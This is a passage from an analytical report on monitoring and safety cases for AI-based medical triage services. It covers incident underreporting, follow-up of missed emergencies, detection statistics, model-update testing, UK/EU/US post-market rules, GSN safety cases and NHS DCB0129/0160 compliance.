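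NHS England replied that safety incidents were "extremely rare", according to Digital Health News' *Patient harm linked to GP tech is ‘underreported’, says report*. Some researchers had reached the same view of remote primary care. They may be right, but a shortage of reports is weak evidence that incidents are rare when staff often don't report them. HSSIB had recommended that NHS England evaluate the risks. In its formal response, published in HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England agreed that an evaluation would be useful but said it had no funding to carry one out directly. It planned to explore other ways of getting one by autumn 2025.

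Two years later, HSSIB found the same problem in a different service, which GPs use to ask hospital specialists for advice. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems*, an interim report from August 2026, describes a search of 493,710 incident records from 2023 to 2025. The database had no category for this service, so the investigators had to search for phrases. They found 25 relevant reports of actual or potential physical harm. Hospital or mental health trusts had filed all of them, several on behalf of GPs. GPs made more than 8.5 million requests over the same period. HSSIB could not determine how common harm was. Wessex LMCs (2026), which represents GPs, concluded that general practice incidents "cannot currently be reliably identified in national data".

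Older figures suggest the size of the gap between harm and reporting. NHS England's *Primary care patient safety strategy* puts avoidable significant harm in English general practice at 20,000 to 30,000 incidents a year. *Generating learning from patient safety incident reports from general practice* states that an earlier national database for England and Wales received just over 40,000 reports from general practice in about a decade.

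Reports can't reliably show a trend either. Suppose a tool misses 50 emergencies in one year and staff report 10% of them. The next year it misses 100, but staff are busier and report 5%. The service receives five reports in both years. Detailed reports can still explain how a failure happened, as in the skin cancer case, so services should keep collecting them.

### Following every patient

To measure missed emergencies, a service has to record every contact, even an unfinished one, with the patient's identity, the whole conversation, the disposition and the software version. It then has to link these records to any ambulance calls, emergency visits, admissions and deaths within 3 days and within 30 days of the contact.

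Linking records produces many false leads. If 11% of patients with low-urgency dispositions went to an emergency department anyway, as the 111 callers did, 10,000 such dispositions would be followed by 1,100 visits, few of them for real emergencies. The service could therefore limit its review to deaths, intensive care stays and admissions for conditions such as heart attack, stroke and sepsis. Clinicians would read the conversation and the hospital notes for each case and judge whether the patient already needed emergency care at first contact. They would also have to verify the emergencies that the tool caught, because the miss rate is the share of all emergencies that the tool missed.

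Some patients never reach a hospital, so nurses should also ring a random sample of patients given low-urgency dispositions, as in the trial of unsupervised interviews. These calls can reach a patient in time to help, but they find missed emergencies slowly. If one contact in 100 is an emergency and the tool misses 10% of emergencies, it misses one in every 1,000 contacts. Nurses who ring 50 patients a day would find a missed emergency about every 20 days.

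A service would find more missed emergencies by ringing higher-risk patients more often. If it rang half of the patients with chest pain, breathlessness or a sudden headache, and 5% of the rest, it could estimate the total by counting each miss in the first group as 2 and each miss in the second as 20. Six misses in the first group and one in the second would give an estimate of about 32. This estimate is rough because 20 of the 32 come from a single miss. Leaving out the second group would make the tool look much safer than it is, because of the same verification bias that distorts accuracy studies.

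Near misses are also evidence. If the app tells Martin to see his GP and his wife drives him to A&E with a heart attack, the app has missed an emergency even though he recovers. Reviewers should also look at patients who come back within hours with worse symptoms, and at cases where a nurse raised the urgency. They should read the app's conversations with all these patients to find where the interview failed.

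The service then needs separate results for each group of patients and type of complaint, and someone responsible for reviewing them. In its 2026 investigation, HSSIB saw a national dashboard that showed how quickly specialists answered GPs, but found no regional health board using it to monitor delays proactively.

The service must decide in advance which results will make it restrict the tool or switch it off. HSSIB describes agreeing on when a risk becomes unacceptable as part of managing that risk. Managers who wait to decide until misses appear will be tempted to explain them away, especially if they have a rollout deadline. One restriction could be that a nurse reviews every chest pain case that the tool rates as low urgency. A clinician outside the rollout team should have the power to impose this restriction. The service can switch the tool off only if it still has enough staff to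 answer the phones, so cutting those jobs weakens its main safeguard.

### How soon a rise would show

Suppose a tool normally misses 5% of emergencies and a fault raises the rate to 10%. The service wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With *p*₀ as the old rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the approximate number of verified emergencies needed is:

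*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

This comes to [(0.358 + 0.252) ÷ 0.05]², or about 150 emergencies. If one contact in 100 is an emergency, the service must fully follow up 15,000 contacts. The table shows how long that takes with 1,000 contacts a day, not counting the days spent waiting for outcomes and reviewing them.

| Miss rate rises from 5% to | Emergencies needed | Contacts needed | Days | Emergencies missed by then |
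|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.5% | 540 | 54,000 | 54 | 40 |
| 10% | 150 | 15,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 15% | 45 | 4,500 | 5 | 7 |

A large service could therefore find a serious fault within weeks, though only after several patients had come to harm or narrowly escaped it. A single practice with 30 contacts a day would need about 16 months to detect a rise to 10%, so practices have to pool their data. A patient group that accounts for 5% of emergencies would produce 150 emergencies only after 300,000 contacts, which would take ten months even at the large service. This delay is a good reason for nurses to ring more patients from small groups.

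The alarm threshold has to be a whole number of misses. With 150 emergencies, an alarm at 12 misses would detect the rise 83% of the time but go off falsely 7% of the time. Setting it at 13 reduces false alarms to 4% but also lowers detection to 75%. For a tool that may be sending patients with heart attacks home, 12 seems the better choice, because a false alarm leads only to some extra nurse reviews and an investigation.

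These figures assume complete follow-up. If the service finds every emergency that the tool catches but only half of those it misses, a true rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% looks like a rise from 2.6% to 5.3%. Detecting that rise takes about 275 verified emergencies and 29,000 contacts, nearly twice as many as with complete follow-up.

Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. A running score, known as a cumulative sum chart, handles repeated checks better. In this example, each missed emergency adds 0.69 to the score, each one caught subtracts 0.05, and the score never falls below zero. One miss outweighs about 13 catches, so a cluster of misses raises the score quickly. The service uses simulations to set an alarm level that gives an acceptable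 number of false alarms.

A service can act on some failures without calculating anything. If a patient typed "crushing chest pain" and the tool recommended seeing a pharmacist, the service should restrict the tool that day.

### When the model changes

The results may stop being valid when the software changes, and the triage company may not have made the change, because many products will run on a language model that another company supplies and updates. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the FDA lists limited knowledge of these outside models among the risks of generative AI devices. Lenz adds that US quality rules require makers to verify a device again after a design change, but that a generative AI device's performance may drift even without such a change. The patients can change too, for example if they learn which answers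 get them an appointment.

A comparison of triage systems for Australia's national helpline shows how hard it is to judge a replacement. *Assessing the Safety of a New Clinical Decision Support System*, by Luckraj, Strazzari and colleagues, tested the old and new systems on the same 47 vignettes. The new system was right more often (66% compared with 57%) and over-triaged less, but it under-triaged nine vignettes (19%), while the old one under-triaged seven (15%). The researchers concluded that the new system was at least as safe. A difference of two vignettes is too small to show that it was less safe, but it can't support their conclusion either.

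The new system also missed 3 of the 13 emergencies: a flare-up of chronic lung disease, a kidney stone and malaria. After the supplier investigated, the system got two of the three right in a second round. This kind of retest shows whether a repair worked on known cases. The service also needs to test the system on emergencies the supplier has never seen, because the repair may work only on the known ones.

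An update to a language model should reopen testing in roughly this order:

1. The contract requires the supplier to keep the current version running and to give notice of any change. Covington reports that the FDA has asked about using contracts and technical controls in this way.
2. The service runs a fixed set of cases every night to detect unannounced changes. Innolitics proposed nightly runs to the FDA in 2024.
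3. Before the switch, the new version must pass the original tests, new emergencies and simulated interviews.
4. A small share of patients use the new version first, and nurses ring all those with low-urgency dispositions.
5. The service starts a new count of emergencies and misses, because good results from the old version could hide bad ones from the new.

Correcting a clinic's opening hours requires only a check of the directory, but a new model or new instructions should trigger all five steps. This limits how often a supplier can reasonably update. A service with fewer than 500 contacts a day needs more than a month to collect the 15,000 required to detect a doubling of its miss rate, so monthly updates would replace each version too soon. Running two versions side by side to tell a 5% miss rate from a 10% miss rate takes even more data, about 340 emergencies for each version.

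### Legal duties after approval

MHRA's *Summary of main changes introduced with the post-market surveillance statutory instrument* (2025) describes Great Britain's stronger rules for devices placed on the market or put into service from 16 June 2025. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* gives manufacturers 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Delayed diagnosis counts as indirect harm, and an incident can be serious even if the patient avoided serious harm by luck. If Martin's app missed his heart attack and he survived, the manufacturer would probably have 15 days to report it, since its risk analysis should already have covered that danger.

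The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, so they do little about misses that nobody discovers. Manufacturers must also have systems to detect trends, and must report a significant increase over preset thresholds if they think it could change the balance of risks and benefits. This resembles a stopping limit, but the manufacturer makes the judgement, and the resulting report to the regulator might not stop the tool. Software that only signposts patients may not count as a medical device, in which case none of these duties apply.

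England's clinical safety standards also place duties on health services, but none of the providers in the 2026 HSSIB investigation could show that they had met those duties for the national referral system. National bodies disagreed about whether each GP practice, a group of practices or the regional board was responsible.

The British rules follow the EU's closely. Kennedys' *UK’s Strengthened Post-Market Surveillance Requirements for Medical Devices* described the draft as mirroring EU law, and Emergo by UL's *MHRA finalizes legislation post market surveillance requirements* says the final version has a similar aim to the EU rules. The EU has the same three reporting deadlines. It also requires periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. A yearly report could cover several versions of a language model, so it should give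 results for each. The EU's AI Act adds its own monitoring duty for high-risk systems.

US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to which their device may have contributed. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in use, including what should trigger a reassessment. According to Medical Device Network, the agency believes tests on past data and fixed benchmarks provide a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in real use.

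In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks who should do the monitoring if it approves devices with more uncertainty in return for closer monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies among the candidates. For triage, no single party has all the data, because the manufacturer holds the conversations and the hospitals know what happened to the patients. Regulators would have to require them to share data if approval is to depend on monitoring.

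A second model could do some of the supervising by reading every conversation, which would be too much work for clinicians, and flagging those with no question about how a headache began. But the transcript wouldn't show what the patient would have answered, and the second model might miss the same things as the first. The FDA is also considering how much control it needs over updates. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change. A note would not be enough for a new model in a triage tool.

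### Healthdirect's published process

Healthdirect Australia reports that it checks its triage service by auditing a sample of calls to its nurses, surveying thousands of users a year and monitoring their feedback. It introduced its new system on the helpline in one state in 2022, extended it nationally in 2023 and only later put it online. It also commissioned the Australian Institute of Health Innovation to review the system's accuracy, safety and effectiveness two years after launch. The institute is a university body with relevant expertise, but it is not completely independent because it helped test the systems from which Healthdirect chose.

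The published process does not mention linking triage records to hospital visits or deaths. Call audits can show whether a nurse asked sensible questions. Surveys can show whether users were satisfied, but a patient whom the service wrongly reassured may be very satisfied when surveyed.

The helpline and the online symptom checker use the same triage tool, as Healthdirect's *How we use AI* explains, but they need separate monitoring. Luckraj and colleagues cite a 2021 audit in which the helpline's nurses corrected under-triage by the software then in use. Nobody corrects the symptom checker's advice, so good results from the helpline don't show that the symptom checker is safe on its own.

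According to Healthdirect, people use the symptom checker nearly 2 million times a year, and they do so anonymously. Anonymity may encourage them to ask about embarrassing symptoms, but it prevents Healthdirect from linking their answers to health records or calling them back. Healthdirect could invite users to leave a phone number, though those who did might differ from those who didn't. Emergency departments could also ask arriving patients whether they had used the checker and what it had advised. This would find some missed emergencies, but only among people who reached a hospital.

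### What monitoring cannot detect

Even complete linkage cannot show whether call handlers would have missed more or fewer emergencies than the tool, because that takes a comparison group.

Missed cases of rare conditions are nearly as difficult to detect. If a condition accounts for one contact in 100,000, a service with 1,000 contacts a day sees it about once every three months. The tool could miss every case for a year and there would be only three or four, which reviewers might attribute to bad luck. Harm that develops slowly can also fall outside the follow-up period. A cancer that the tool classified as a rash may not lead to a hospital visit for six months, and by then few people will connect it to the tool.

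Some people who need care are never recorded as contacts. Several patients told HSSIB that they believed they could no longer phone or visit their practice, and some had not sought advice when they needed it. At one practice, investigators saw a father come in at 9.30am, after a night shift, because his son was unwell. He had tried the online form, but it had closed for the day. The receptionist had no appointments left and told him to ring 111. Monitoring that starts with completed forms would not count his son, even if the boy turned out to be seriously ill.

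## A worked safety case for an AI triage service

A health service may have test results, a regulator's certificate and a monitoring plan, but it still has to combine them into an argument that other people can check. Safety engineers have a notation for such arguments, and two English standards require suppliers and health services to write them down.

### From a hazard to an argument

Early safety cases were often long texts that readers struggled to follow. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which sets out the argument as a diagram.

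| Element | Shape | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: a claim | Rectangle | The app asks every patient with a headache how it began |
| Strategy: how a goal divides into smaller ones | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in the log |
| Context: the conditions under which a claim holds | Rounded rectangle | Adults only, with a nurse on duty at night |
| Solution: evidence | Circle | Results of simulated headache interviews |
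| Undeveloped goal: a claim without support so far | Rectangle with a diamond below | The app notices when it has misunderstood a patient |

An arrow with a solid head links a goal to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head links it to its context. The undeveloped goal may be the most valuable symbol, because it shows a gap in the argument that the writer of a long report could leave unmentioned.

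Aftab shows how to build such a diagram for a prototype chatbot that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. The chatbot multiplies a woman's weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. The analyst applies guidewords such as "no", "less", "more" and "other than" to each message in the conversation. When a woman gives her weight, "other than" leads the analyst to consider a different unit. If she types 154, meaning pounds, and the chatbot treats the number as kilograms, it will recommend about 139 units a day in the third trimester instead of 63.

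The analyst enters this in the hazard log under "incorrect dose" and rates its severity as catastrophic. The requirements follow from the cause. The chatbot must ask for the weight in kilograms, repeat the weight and trimester back to the woman, and wait for her to confirm them. In the diagram, each requirement becomes a goal supported by test reports.

The chatbot should recognise when it may have misunderstood, because it can be confident about a weight that looks plausible but is wrong. The safety case marks this goal as undeveloped because nothing in the insulin chatbot supports it. Aftab had built a separate model that could do something similar, but the chatbot did not include it. That model's average uncertainty score was 0.10 for familiar kinds of message and 2.03 for unfamiliar ones.

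Aftab also applied the method to an automated caller that NHS hospitals use to check on patients after cataract surgery. One hazard is that the caller fails to refer a patient with a complication, who could then lose much of their sight. In workshops, developers and clinicians rated the likelihood as low because of safeguards such as human review of uncertain calls. Their reasons were sensible, but a workshop's rating is weaker evidence than a measured rate of missed referrals.

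Only three people assessed the finished safety case in interviews, so the study can't show that the method makes services safer. Aftab leaves open whether the method suits language models. Its search for hazards would probably still work, because a language model can also skip a question or misread an answer. Testing a language model is harder because it may word its questions differently each time.

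### DCB0129 and DCB0160

England has one standard for makers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy them, DCB0160. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a maker can use the same DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each organisation has to assess the risks of its own deployment. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out each assessment. The maker's officer would check that a triage app asks how a headache began, and the health service's officer would check that a nurse is available at 3 a.m. to act on the answer.

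NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report that summarises the argument and evidence. The log must cover each hazard from discovery to monitoring and record every update.

The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018, before chatbots built on language models. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups in 2025 found gaps in the standards on AI and on monitoring after launch. NHS England told HSSIB it would publish new versions by autumn 2026. But the consultation ran until 11 September, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, and no new versions appear to have come out by early December.

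Health and care bodies also need only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is a legal requirement. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use it. Until then, a health service should write the requirements into its contracts.

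### One entry in the hazard log

The hazard log of an invented triage service might look like this for the woman with the sudden headache. "Omission" is one of the five guidewords Aftab used for the cataract caller, along with "commission", "early", "late" and "value".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The app sends home a patient with a bleed around the brain |
| Cause | Omission: the app never asks how the headache began |
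| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Likelihood without controls | Medium |
| Risk without controls | 4 out of 5: the service must remove or control the hazard |
| Requirement for the maker | The app asks how quickly the pain peaked, and passes the patient to a nurse if the answer is missing or unclear |
| Requirement for the health service | A nurse responds within ten minutes, day or night |
| Evidence | Simulated interviews and timed test calls at night |
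| Likelihood with controls | Very low |
| Remaining risk | 3 out of 5: acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical |
| Next review | After any change to the software or the nurses' hours |

The risk scores come from the NHS matrix that Aftab used, which combines five levels of severity with five of likelihood. A catastrophic hazard never scores below 3, however unlikely it is. The service therefore has to explain why it can't do more to reduce the risk, such as having a nurse ring everyone with a headache.

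"Very low" also needs a number, since even one in 100,000 contacts would mean three or four such patients a year at a service with 1,000 contacts a day.

### The claims and what would defeat them

The invented service covers adults with new symptoms in one region. Its app can direct them to emergency care, a GP, a pharmacy or self-care. The region receives 1,000 contacts a day, 10 of them emergencies. It also keeps its phone lines open.

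The region's top claim is that the app, together with its nurses and phone lines, gets adults with emergencies to emergency care about as reliably as 111 advisers do, without sending many more people there needlessly. "The app is acceptably safe" would be too vague. Here, "about as reliably" means that the service misses at most five more emergencies in every 100 than the advisers do, a limit chosen for illustration. The argument follows the patient from the first message to the journey to hospital, then covers how the region keeps the service safe.

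| Claim | Evidence | Illustrative threshold | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: the app advises only adults with symptoms it covers, and passes everyone else to a person | Testers pose as parents of sick children and as people with other problems | At most 1 failure in 473 different attempts | Parents get advice for a baby by entering their own age |
| Red flags: the app asks about all the relevant ones before it gives a non-emergency disposition | Simulated patients who volunteer little, then real transcripts | No omissions in 299 different cases | The app often skips one vital question, such as how a headache began |
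| Disposition: the app recognises emergencies about as well as 111 advisers | The app and an adviser assess the same patients, and researchers trace them all | With 95% confidence, at most five percentage points more misses and five more needless referrals | The app misses far more emergencies in one group, such as women with heart attacks |
| Action: patients follow urgent advice | Patients' stated plans and hospital arrival times | 90% of those sent to emergency care arrive, or speak to a clinician, within two hours | People using the app in a second language go much less often |
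| Safety net: patients with too low a disposition get a second chance | Nurses' calls to real patients and to actors with deliberately wrong dispositions | Nurses reach half of the missed emergencies within four hours | Nurses ring only the patients whom the app has flagged |
| Monitoring: the region notices if the app gets worse | Hospital and death records, and a drill with a deliberate fault | The region detects a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% within 11,000 contacts | Records are missing for many patients whom the app sent home |
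| Updates: patients use only versions that the region has approved | The version recorded with every conversation, and nightly tests | No conversations on an unapproved version | The supplier changes the model without notice |

These thresholds show the form a safety case could take, but a real service would have to justify its own. The 473 attempts and 299 cases would each show a failure rate below 1%.

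Having another language model check thousands of interviews for missing questions would be convenient for the maker, but its grades would be weak support for these claims. Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade their two triage tools on the same six-point scale that clinicians used. It preferred the same tool as the clinicians, but its scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with theirs, at about 0.19 on average. This may be partly because the clinicians gave the better tool high marks for nearly everything. Even so, clinicians should grade the interviews used to decide whether the app goes into use.

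Readability formulas are also a poor guide to whether patients will understand the advice. In the same study, the rule-augmented tool's text scored as easier to read on a standard formula (87 compared with 73), but clinicians and lay readers both found the other tool clearer. The region would learn more by asking patients what they plan to do.

A service can also meet every threshold and still fail the top claim. Suppose the app asks the decisive question in 95% of emergencies, gives the right disposition in 95% of those interviews, and 95% of those patients follow the advice. Of 1,000 people with emergencies, 857 would go to emergency care and 143 would not. A safety net that caught half of the 143 would still miss 71. If nurses rang only patients whom the app had flagged, they might reach only 10% of the 143 and miss 129.

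The region therefore needs to measure directly how many people with emergencies reach care, in addition to running the separate tests. If too few reach care, the separate tests help show which part of the service to repair.

### Releasing the app in stages

A staged release lets the region collect this evidence before it relies on the app.

In silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, patients answer the app's questions but don't see its disposition, and a 111 adviser decides where they go. In the next stage, supervised use, the app sends emergency instructions immediately, but a nurse approves every other disposition before the patient sees it.

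With limited autonomy, some patients get the app's advice without a nurse's approval. To decide who gets a nurse, the region should use the patient's own label for the problem and the answers to the red-flag questions, including missing and unclear answers. If it used only the label, keeping nurses for chest pain and leaving usually minor complaints such as indigestion to the app, Martin might well choose indigestion and get advice that no nurse had approved. Wider use extends this autonomy to most patients and then to other regions, each of which needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

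To move from one stage to the next, the service must achieve a set of results, called a gate. People who hold the three positions would set the gates differently. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Gate | Proof first | Early use under monitoring | A clinician in every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From silent running to supervised use | 500 emergencies show that the app is within five points of the advisers | 124 emergencies show that it is within ten points | Nurses at normal workload correct 80% of planted misses and wrongly downgrade at most 1% of emergencies |
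| From supervised use to limited autonomy | A randomised trial with about 1,900 emergencies finds that patients reach care as reliably as before, within five points | Record linkage works, a deliberate fault sets off the alarm, and a clinician outside the rollout team can switch the app off | Closed, except for immediate emergency instructions |
| From limited autonomy to wider use | The region publishes results for each group of patients, and a second region repeats them | Three months pass without a result that would restrict the app | Other regions may adopt supervised use if they have enough nurses |

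The first gate is based on the assumption that the app and the advisers disagree on a fifth of emergencies. If everyone who makes contact in the region takes part, collecting 500 emergencies takes 50 days and collecting 124 takes less than two weeks. The randomised trial adds about 190 days, so requiring proof first takes roughly eight months of contacts, plus the time to follow up the last patients.

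For people who want a clinician in every decision, the nurses' performance matters more than the app's. If the app misses 20% of emergencies and the nurses meet the standard in the table, about 5% of emergencies are still missed after review. A service whose nurses do not meet the standard would have to change its review process before adding patients.

The gate to limited autonomy is the most important one, because patients who pass through the service after it no longer have a nurse who could correct the app. The region therefore has to count the app's original dispositions as well as the corrected ones. It should also keep enough nurses so that the service can return to an earlier stage.

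National regulation may move in the same direction. In September 2026 the national commission on AI in healthcare recommended staged authorisation, in which new models would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through their performance in use, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, as National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports. The MHRA's announcement gives no figures for the performance required. Staged authorisation would be closest to early use if the standard for starting is low, and closest to requiring proof first if the standard for full authorisation is high.

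### When the decision comes before the safety case

Safety cases can become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. The review of the RAF's loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 found that people involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for 30 years. A triage service could make the same mistake by treating a year without complaints as evidence of safety, or by announcing a national launch date and then asking its safety officer for a report.

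Defenders of safety cases reply that this is a reason to write them differently. The region could publish its thresholds, and the findings that would defeat its case, before it has any results, and pay an outside team to look for those findings. The safety case for Aftab's insulin chatbot shows that a gap can be recorded openly. But the chatbot was a research prototype, so nobody had to meet a launch date. A supplier with a signed contract has more reason to describe an undeveloped goal as a minor issue to be handled later.

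Many services never write a safety case, even a biased one. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, whose replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital technology. Of the deployments with usable data, 17.3% had documents for both standards and 70.1% had documents for neither. Only 13 organisations reported full compliance for every technology they used, but one of them used 50, so full compliance is possible on a fairly large scale.

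The study counted documents without judging their quality. Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that organisations had barely adapted from templates, copied from elsewhere or failed to update after the system changed. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. They may then have to challenge senior managers during a purchase.

They also have little time. A follow-up analysis from August 2026, summarised by BMJ Group, found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. Trusts in the original study used an average of 107 technologies, or about 80 for each full-time officer. That leaves fewer than three working days a year for each technology, and the real figure may be lower because many officers do the work alongside other duties. Checking the seven claims for the invented app would take far longer.

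A missing document does not prove that a system is dangerous. Some organisations told the researchers that they review older systems only after a serious incident or when an upgrade is due. That is a poor policy, but an old appointment system has a record of use, which a new triage app does not. 8fold Governance, a clinical safety consultancy, agrees that organisations apply the standards inconsistently, but wants the debate to focus less on the apparent scale of non-compliance. Mawson (2026), in *Comment*, finds tick-box compliance among developers and the organisations that use their products. Mawson also runs a consultancy, and two of the compliance study's four researchers have businesses that sell clinical safety services. They know the problem well, but would benefit from more spending on it.

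Replacing the standards would not obviously help. The focus groups in NHS England's review found no existing alternative that could do the same job, and wanted stronger checks on compliance. Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central, preferably public, database of makers' safety case reports. The follow-up analysis suggests that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, should enforce the standards. Inspectors would have to test the arguments in the safety cases as well as check that the documents exist, or services would just fill in more templates.

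Neither analysis covered general practice, where a triage app would often be used and where organisations probably have less access to safety officers. The invented region could write one shared assessment for all its practices and leave each to check what differs locally, such as opening hours and who reads urgent messages. This would save a lot of work, but a practice could sign the shared document without checking anything. Having test patients contact each practice through the app at awkward hours would show whether the documented arrangements exist.
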